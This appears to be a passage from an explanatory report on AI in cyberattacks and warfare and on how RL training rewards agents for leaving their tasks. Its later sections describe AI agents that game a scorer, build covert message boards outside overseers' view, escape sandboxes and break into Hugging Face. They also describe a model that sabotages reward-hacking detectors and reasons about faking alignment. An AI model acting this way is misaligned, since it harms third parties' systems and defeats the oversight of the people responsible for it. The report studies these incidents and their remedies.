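Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It found that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and that AI made their attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper but gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. This supports concerns about neglected systems more than those about newly discovered flaws. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, similarly expects thinly defended organisations, such as small water companies, hospitals and local governments, to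 suffer most. Skilled attackers may previously have thought these targets not worth the effort, but automation reduces the effort needed.

### Tiered access

A request often doesn't reveal its purpose, so AI companies also check who is asking. Under tiered access, the public gets a model that refuses riskier hacking requests, while users the company has vetted get fewer refusals or a more capable model. Meserole, who heads an industry group funded by AI developers, thinks giving defenders such abilities first is one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks.

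Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that build or maintain widely used software. The first 12 companies to join included Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft. The programme had grown to about 50 partners by May, and Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Through a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, security professionals who search for vulnerabilities or carry out authorised attacks can use Anthropic's models without some of the safeguards against misuse.

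OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, as well as a restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI told TRT Haber that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra limits high-risk hacking help and that users who want broader access must go through extra vetting (*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). Public models are still useful to defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that many of them can find large numbers of flaws, though they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

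Tiered access is meant to delay the attacker's exploit until defenders have installed the patch. The NCSC estimates that frontier models are four to six months ahead of open-weight ones. Serious flaws found through Project Glasswing take two weeks to patch on average. If users install the patch within another 45 days, the whole process takes about two months, which is shorter than the frontier models' lead.

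The calculation leaves out the time a finding waits before anyone reports it. On 2 November, Anthropic had more than 30,000 suspected flaws that it had not yet added to its ledger. It had added 4,613 entries in about two months, and at that rate the rest would take more than a year. Open-weight models may have caught up by then. Anthropic has since offered maintainers a scanner so they can check findings themselves. This may shorten the queue, but it leaves maintainers with more of the work.

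Restricted access also makes a company's claims harder to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge its results. Anthropic's reason is that publishing flaws before users have installed fixes would put those users at risk. That justifies keeping a flaw secret for a time, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's counts of fixes don't match.

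Attackers don't need the restricted models. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap, capable and had no observable safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. Vetting by Anthropic or OpenAI has no effect on such attacks. Amazon also recorded campaigns, probably using ARTEX, in which agents searched for other people's passwords and keys to commercial AI models and used stolen keys to pay for further searches. A company may therefore have vetted the owner of an account but not the person using it. Developers can also train a new model on a stronger model's outputs, and Meserole warns that this can transfer the skill without the safeguards.

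Still, restrictions keep some abilities from attackers for a while. Hacktron, a security company, tested how well models could adapt an exploit for the PHP flaw to a new target. Frontier models did this in hours, but the open models it tried failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow. So tiered access probably helps most against attacks that need the newest skills, and little against attacks on old, known weaknesses.

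Limiting access to vetted defenders can also hurt those who don't get in. Suppose an attacker with an unrestricted open-weight model has an exploit on day 1, and a small hospital's technician could have installed a protection on day 2 with an agent's help. If the agent refuses and vetting takes ten days, the hospital is exposed for 11 days instead of 1. The technician could use the attacker's model, but would then lack the advantage vetted defenders have. A small organisation with no security staff may never apply for vetting.

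The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, described a similar divide in October 2025, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*. He expected a "whole swathe" of the economy to be unable to use AI for defence and to go through "quite a painful correction", but thought the country would end up much safer. Defenders could therefore benefit over a decade even if many of them lose badly in the next year or two.

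### The NCSC's assessment in December 2026

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, called the Zero Energy results a significant step up when AISI published them on 1 December. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), he argues that frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

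He warned against taking the result as proof that a model could beat a capable security team, but noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

Haigh advises repairing flaws within hours instead of days, which would shorten the time that systems are exposed. Other measures work even when a repair comes late. An organisation can disconnect systems that don't need the internet, put the rest behind a secure login, watch constantly for intruders, and practise isolating and restoring damaged systems. Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new and that the necessary tools already exist, but he thinks it has become more urgent.

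The NCSC recommends replacing or disconnecting old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, their owners should assume that an intruder may already be inside, Help Net Security reports. These systems would otherwise stay exposed indefinitely, but disconnecting them can leave people without a service they depend on. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, many of its online benefit systems were still unavailable on the fifth day.

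## How agents learn to fight in simulation

Fighting is well suited to learning through practice, for much the same reasons as hacking. A simulator can determine who won, and an agent that crashes can start again at once. In August 2020, an agent trained this way beat an experienced American fighter pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). Agents have since flown a real fighter jet against a crewed one, and some drones used in war can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator.

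### Practice in a simulated F-16

The 2020 contest was the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Eight teams entered. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second.

The simulator modelled the flight of an F-16 in detail. An agent set the throttle and moved the aircraft's control surfaces 50 times per simulated second, so a fight of the maximum five minutes contained 15,000 such decisions. The gun was a narrow cone, two degrees wide, extending from the aircraft's nose. An opponent inside the cone, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, lost health at this rate:

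damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

The rate was 0 at 3,000 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet.

The simulator rewarded an agent only for causing damage, which a beginner almost never does because the cone is only about 100 feet across at its far end. To give their agent something to learn from, Pope and colleagues added smaller rewards based on expert knowledge of air combat. Such rewards can distract an agent from the real goal, as they did when Muzsai and colleagues trained a hacking agent. The Lockheed agent had three sets of flying skills, each with its own rewards, and a "policy selector" that learned which set to use at each point in a fight.

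The training method also rewarded variety. Over a whole fight, the agent tried to maximise the sum of:

reward + α × entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions, and α sets how much weight entropy gets. If two manoeuvres work equally well, the agent does better by using both than by settling on one. This keeps it exploring, and it may find a manoeuvre that a pilot would not have taught it.

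An agent also needs opponents that match its skill as it improves. In self-play, it can fight its own latest version, but if it does, it may forget how to beat older tactics. Tactic A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, so an agent can cycle through the three without improving overall, even while it wins most of its fights. Developers can prevent this by keeping earlier copies as opponents, much as Pahwa and colleagues kept several versions of their attacker and defender. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, agents also flew practice matches against DARPA's own agents, other teams' agents and human pilots.

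No pilot can match the amount of practice an agent can get in simulation. The pilot who lost to an AI in a 2020 DARPA trial had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. A thousand simulators running at normal speed would give an agent 2,000 hours of practice in two hours.

### How the winning agent beat the pilot

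The winning agent came from Heron Systems, a small American company. It beat the pilot, call sign "Banger", in five straight dogfights (DARPA, 2020). The Lockheed agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

Heron's agent often flew straight at its opponent and fired as the two aircraft closed. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) compares the agents' flying to "playing chicken". US Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks and require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart, because a misjudgement could kill both pilots. The simulator had no such rules, and its damage formula favoured getting as close as 500 feet.

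The simulator also gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, information that no pilot has. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the agent's aim "superhuman", but he cautioned that such perfect information never exists in real combat (Aviation Today, 2020). The 5–0 score is therefore good evidence of the agent's skill at this game, but much weaker evidence of how it would have done with a real radar against an opponent it could lose sight of.

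### From simulation to real aircraft

In December 2022, DARPA's teams loaded their agents into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) notes that the agents moved from simulation to a real aircraft in less than three years. In 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air. They included "nose-to-nose" dogfights, but officials did not publish who won. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights.

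An agent can lose thousands of simulated aircraft in a day, but the Air Force could not risk losing one X-62A in real flight, and 21 flights are far too few to learn air combat from scratch. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights, zero interventions would be compatible with a true intervention rate of up to 13% of flights.

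A racing drone called Swift shows how developers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel describe how Swift learned to race in simulation and then flew a real course using its own camera and motion sensors. They recorded how the real drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulator's, built those differences into the simulator, and trained Swift further.

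Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. If Swift and the champions were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 races about one time in five, so the score alone is weak evidence that it was better. Its fastest race, about half a second quicker than the best human time, is stronger evidence. But Swift had trained for this course, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it could fail if the surroundings looked different.

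### AI-piloted aircraft and drones in 2025 and 2026

Under AI control, the X-62A has also intercepted a crewed T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that the X-62A used an infrared sensor to demonstrate how such intercepts might work. This is closer to real combat than a simulator that supplies the target's exact position. The Air Force wants to apply the programme's lessons to uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters, according to Defense News (2024).

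Militaries already use small drones with some autonomy in combat. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian drone that circles until it attacks. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and strike targets without a radio link. In June 2025, Ukraine struck Russian airfields with drones that could adjust their route after losing contact, although operators still selected the final target groups. These cases don't show that the drones learned to fight through practice, because software can learn to recognise a tank from labelled pictures.

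How much a weapon does on its own also depends on policy. Anduril, an American arms maker, sells Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to attack. Changing that rule could make the same drone an autonomous weapon without any new skill.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the US armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but this covers all drones, not only autonomous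 ones.

Oversight of military AI has sometimes lagged behind its development. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the sample is too small to describe the rest.

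### Supervising decisions that take fractions of a second

Suppose two jets fly towards each other at 400 knots each. They close at about 1,350 feet per second and cross the simulator's whole gun zone, from 3,000 feet to 500, in under two seconds. The agent adjusts its controls more than 90 times in that time. Kaufmann and colleagues put the delay between seeing and acting at about 220 milliseconds for expert drone pilots and 40 milliseconds for Swift. Noticing a manoeuvre, judging it and then pressing a switch takes a supervisor longer than a trained reaction.

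People can't approve each decision at that speed, but before a flight they can set limits on where the agent may go, for how long and what it may attack. During the flight, they can watch for breaches and end the mission, and afterwards they can study the recordings. A weapon with a human *in* the loop waits for approval before attacking, while one with a human *on* the loop attacks unless somebody intervenes.

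Having a human on the loop can be less safe than it looks. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target once a minute, the operator has three seconds per target. The drones would also proceed unless the operator objected, so a distracted operator or a broken radio link would have the same effect as approval.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the military to design these weapons so that their users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack.

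The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The directive also doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask for further instructions. A substantial change to its algorithms requires a new review, so an agent that developers keep retraining may need repeated reviews. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also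 waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, and the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

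### The case for speed and the case for approval

Waiting for human approval can make a weapon lose to one that acts on its own. US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it. According to the doctrine, as quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Jamming strengthens this argument, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval. A Pentagon official nevertheless said a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and the doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas".

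Approval lets a person notice that the situation has changed. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, they may attack vehicles that nobody selected, and it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants national law and a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It also notes that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones.

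The two sides differ mainly over whether limits set in advance can replace judgment at the moment of attack. Such limits probably can when a ship defends itself against missiles, because there are only seconds to decide and little else in the air looks like a missile. They replace judgment less well in a town, where a vehicle's purpose can change within minutes and a wrong guess kills civilians. Speed also matters less there if the target is not about to attack. A single rule for all autonomous weapons would therefore be either too slow for some situations or too permissive for others.

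### Whether combat skill threatens oversight by itself

An agent that has learned only to dogfight acts through a throttle and control surfaces. It can't use these to alter a log or change a permission, and practice against other aircraft doesn't teach it to find the computer that stores logs and permissions. The safety pilots on the X-62A had a way to disengage the AI that didn't depend on the AI, so flying better would not have helped the agent keep control.

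An armed drone with combat skills could still escape oversight by destroying its control station or flying out of radio range. To attack its overseers, it would need to be within reach of them and have some reason to treat them as opponents, and a dogfight simulator contains no overseers to practise against. Such an attack is more likely to result from a targeting error or a person's order than from a habit learned in simulated dogfights.

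Anduril's Lattice software coordinates teams of drones under one operator. If an agent on such a network also controlled what the operator saw, it could use its existing permissions to hide an attack, even with no skill at flying or hacking. Hacking skill might also let it reach things those permissions don't cover, such as the logs, the stop command or other drones. It could then use those drones to fight without having learned to fight itself.

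US policy treats hacking and combat skills separately. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to have cybersecurity and protection against tampering, but it exempts autonomous cyber capabilities. A military hacking agent could therefore avoid the review that an armed drone must pass, even if it could take over that drone. CSIS proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right. This would bring more of the network under review, but a hacking agent outside the targeting system would still be exempt.

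## How practice can reward an agent for leaving its task

A coding or hacking agent practises with a command line and often a network. This gives it many more ways than a dogfighting agent has to earn reward without doing the task as its designer intended, some of which involve leaving its environment. Agents in OpenAI's training runs were looking for ways around blocked connections and missing files two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

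### When a shortcut pays better than the task

RL compares attempts by their scores, and a score doesn't show whether the agent took the route its designer had in mind. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in a share q of its attempts and the intended route in the rest. The shortcut succeeds with probability c, the intended route succeeds with probability s, and each success earns a reward of 1. On average, an attempt that uses the shortcut beats the mean reward by:

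advantage of the shortcut = (1 − q) × (c − s)

Suppose the agent tries the shortcut in one attempt out of ten, the shortcut always works, and the intended route works 80% of the time. The shortcut's advantage is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. If a missing file makes the intended route impossible, s is 0 and the advantage rises to 0.9, five times as much. If the shortcut works less often than the intended route, its advantage is negative and training discourages it.

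An impossible task is harmless as long as the agent finds no shortcut, because every attempt fails and training changes nothing. If one attempt succeeds by an unintended route, training can reinforce only that route, and GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one. Training also reinforces the steps that led to the success, such as searching the computer for forgotten permissions, and those steps may be useful on other tasks.

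OpenAI saw agents find shortcuts in a much simpler setting in 2019. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 when all of them were hidden and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and in response the hiders learned to lock the ramps away.

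After hundreds of millions of games, the seekers began to exploit a quirk in the simulated physics that let them move a box while standing on it, which got them over the shelter's walls. The researchers had not planned for this, but the rules allowed it and it won games. In some versions, hiders learned to pick up a box and run away from the play area for good. The researchers stopped this by adding a penalty for leaving. These shortcuts did no harm outside the game, and the researchers could see them by watching a replay.

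### Whether a learned shortcut spreads to other misconduct

If training taught an agent only one shortcut, its developer could fix most of the problem by closing the loophole. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the harm extends beyond the shortcut itself. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were open to those cheats.

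The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. They had not trained it in any other misconduct, but its scores on all their misconduct tests rose sharply when it started cheating. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to weaken tools for detecting reward hacking in 12% of attempts. The tools it produced were 65% as effective as those from a comparison model. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims.

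The researchers supplied the cheats and concentrated the vulnerable tasks, so the study shows that such spreading can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training. They also tested two remedies. Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in chats but left much of its misconduct on agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%.

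The wording result suggests that the spread depends on how the model interprets the cheating. A model that cheats against instructions may learn to break rules more generally, while one that cheats with permission does not. But a model with permission still takes the shortcut. If the shortcut is to break into another company's computers, it does harm even if the model behaves well everywhere else.

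### What OpenAI's agents did in training

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident traces the incident's history back to training tasks in May. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its environment had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, but failed.

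On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the package service asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, agents exploring the service found notes like it and began to add their own. The shared login OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files, so they could set up this message board without breaking into anything. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to get onto the internet, relying partly on information from the board.

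When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found agents that had earned reward by going beyond what their tasks allowed. One had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to where the original was stored and copied it. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time.

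Only the second of these tasks was impossible as given, so fixing broken tasks would not have removed every rewarded shortcut. The second agent also produced exactly the result it was asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that people often want an agent to find hidden efficiencies, which makes it hard to decide during training what should count as cheating.

OpenAI used AI models to review the chains of thought from past runs. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, though most of it was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website. Unauthorised probing of computer systems also increased during one of these runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious forms of it, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI developed this review after the attack, when it knew what to look for,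 so the results don't show that anyone could easily have spotted the trend at the time.

### ExploitGym and the message board

In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must build an exploit for a specified vulnerability in a program and use it to recover a hidden string. According to the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that block hacking requests in its products, to find out the most its models could do.

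Across many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Hard tasks also kept agents working longer, which gave them more time to find the board, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

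Two organisations outside OpenAI investigated what the agents did: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40% of its programs can't be exploited in the required way. That would be at least 269 tasks, but only 198 had never been solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models had found correct answers to some of the 269 by unintended routes.

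OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them, at most around 6%, found and used a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted nearly 1,200 messages. Agents gave each other assignments, and one directed work involving hundreds of others. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own attempts to learn something for the group.

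Within hours, the agents had worked out how to obtain the hidden strings without the required exploits. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a string, so they spent days trying to learn how the scoring worked and how to make a pass look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents ever achieved the general method they were looking for, so the huge joint effort apparently raised no scores. The investigators did not study in detail what each agent finally submitted.

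### The attack on Hugging Face

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts at ExploitGym, or clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one of them found working logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents got into the systems that run Hugging Face's service. According to OpenAI, they eventually ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator control of one group of machines.

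About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that information about the scorer mattered more to the agents. They had AI agents analyse 100 participants that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 had shown interest in the scorer and 89 had wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these classifications closely. Both accounts trace the attack to the agents' efforts to get a passing score.

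Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has explained why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Agents that objected

Many agents wrote in their chains of thought that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but continued the rest of its attack. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. The first agent then dropped the plan.

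Such objections rarely changed what agents did. One noted that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and some saw no way to do it. The agents therefore knew they were breaking the rules, but this knowledge usually had too little influence on their actions.

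### Warnings that did not stop the runs

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this behavior weeks before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages in late June |
| 27 June | Agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
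| 5 July | Agents in control of the package service, after a crash | OpenAI replaced the service, limited what agents could do with it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity linked to the replacement service | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Responders correctly identified where the activity came from, but seem to have treated it as a side effect of a hacking test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand in early July how significant the message board was. The responders fixed the flaw they had found and gave the agents a fresh copy of the service. Within two days, agents had found a new way to leave messages in it.

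The last alert came six days after Hugging Face ended the attack. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The companies found out only on 20 July that they had been investigating the same stolen logins. OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family by 23 July, and it stopped training the model and its derivatives on 25 July.

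### What is known about the cause and what is inferred

OpenAI's records show that training rewarded some unauthorised probing, and that probing became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. They also show that agents built message boards in training before they built them in ExploitGym. The research model trained during the weeks when the first message board was in use.

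It is still an inference that the rewards caused the July attack. OpenAI writes cautiously that rewards like these "can reinforce" out-of-scope behavior and that reinforced communication in training "likely made" the idea of a message board more evident. Other factors could explain at least part of the rise. A more skilled model will find more openings even if it is no more inclined to look for them. The impossible tasks and long running times would also have given a differently trained agent more reason and opportunity to leave its task.

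Reward for shortcuts also does not easily explain why agents risked their own scores to help others. OpenAI suspects that models learned to work together through an official tool during legitimate training, then kept doing so where no such tool was available. One of its researchers gave the investigators a similar explanation, but checking it was outside the scope of their work.

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the agents' instructions mattered a great deal. With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but it suggests that what the models learned in training did not determine their behavior in every setting. The drop is a little surprising because the original instructions had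 already told agents which route to use. General rules about staying within limits may work better than a rule about how to pass a particular test.

The METR and Redwood investigators could not determine what caused the behavior. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how it arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also couldn't test the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. To isolate the effect of the rewards, OpenAI could train two copies of an earlier version of the model, one with the rewarded shortcuts and one without, and give both the same impossible tasks on a closed network.

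The evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that agents had made as tests. Wijk and colleagues found no large ones but could not rule them out. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say it withheld nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

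A wider pattern now looks likely. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The figure doesn't show how serious those incidents were, and it might include both break-ins and the use of logins that someone had left exposed.

### Making honesty pay better than a shortcut

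By the formula for the shortcut's advantage, a remedy has to bring the shortcut's average reward below that of honest work. Suppose a shortcut always works, but a monitor catches 30% of the attempts that use it and cancels their reward. The shortcut then earns 0.7 on average. If agents solve the task honestly 80% of the time, honest work earns 0.8, so training discourages the shortcut.

The same remedy fails on an impossible task. Even if a monitor catches 90% of shortcuts, they still earn 0.1 on average, while an honest attempt earns nothing. The designer could score each caught shortcut −1, which would make cheating worse on average than an honest attempt if the monitor catches more than half of shortcuts. Alternatively, the designer could reward an agent for stopping and reporting that the task is broken. If a correct report earned 0.5, it would also beat the shortcut when the monitor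 catches more than half, and the agent would learn something useful to do instead of only what to avoid.

Rewarding reports creates another shortcut, though. If every report received a reward of 0.5, an agent with a 30% chance of solving a difficult task would do better to call it broken. The reward should therefore go only to correct reports, but developers often don't know which tasks are impossible, as ExploitGym shows. They can get around this by breaking some tasks on purpose, such as by removing a file the agent needs, and rewarding reports on those.

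OpenAI had used a method like this for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Training can evidently make a model more honest about a missing image, but it is much less clear that this carries over to an agent that works for days with access to a network and other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, joined the attack in July.

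In its August report, OpenAI said it planned to train models to be more honest about their actions and failures. It also planned to use separate reward models to discourage unsafe behavior throughout RL, and to train agents to resist messages from unverified sources. A reward model that misses some misconduct could make things worse, because training would then favor the misconduct it doesn't detect.

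### Closed environments, monitored runs and pauses

A closed environment limits the harm an agent can do even if its training still rewards shortcuts. OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment, moved high-risk work into more strongly isolated virtual machines and put two independent barriers between those machines and other networks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a further step to an "offline world" for training and testing its strongest models. That world must contain everything the tasks need. The spreadsheet task of 8 May became impossible because OpenAI had blocked the internet without supplying the files.

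OpenAI also extended its monitoring of agents' chains of thought to RL training and to tests of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the responding teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI, this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI used this incident to improve its searches. An hour would be much better than the 23 days between the security alert of 27 June and the end of ExploitGym on 20 July, though agents can do a lot in an hour.

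*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also paused frontier training more broadly and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. A pause gives engineers time to fix environments and rewards, but the model keeps any habits it has already learned when training resumes.

### Evidence since September 2026

The August changes did not fully contain OpenAI's agents. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI says it contained the incident, and it again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October.

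During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the new environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave their sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune, the agents found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from OpenAI's monitors. This narrow assurance does not rule out routes that take more effort, or routes that monitors would notice but perhaps not in time.

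The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published on 22 October. Their review was a pilot from earlier in 2026, so it provides little evidence about the environments OpenAI has used since October.

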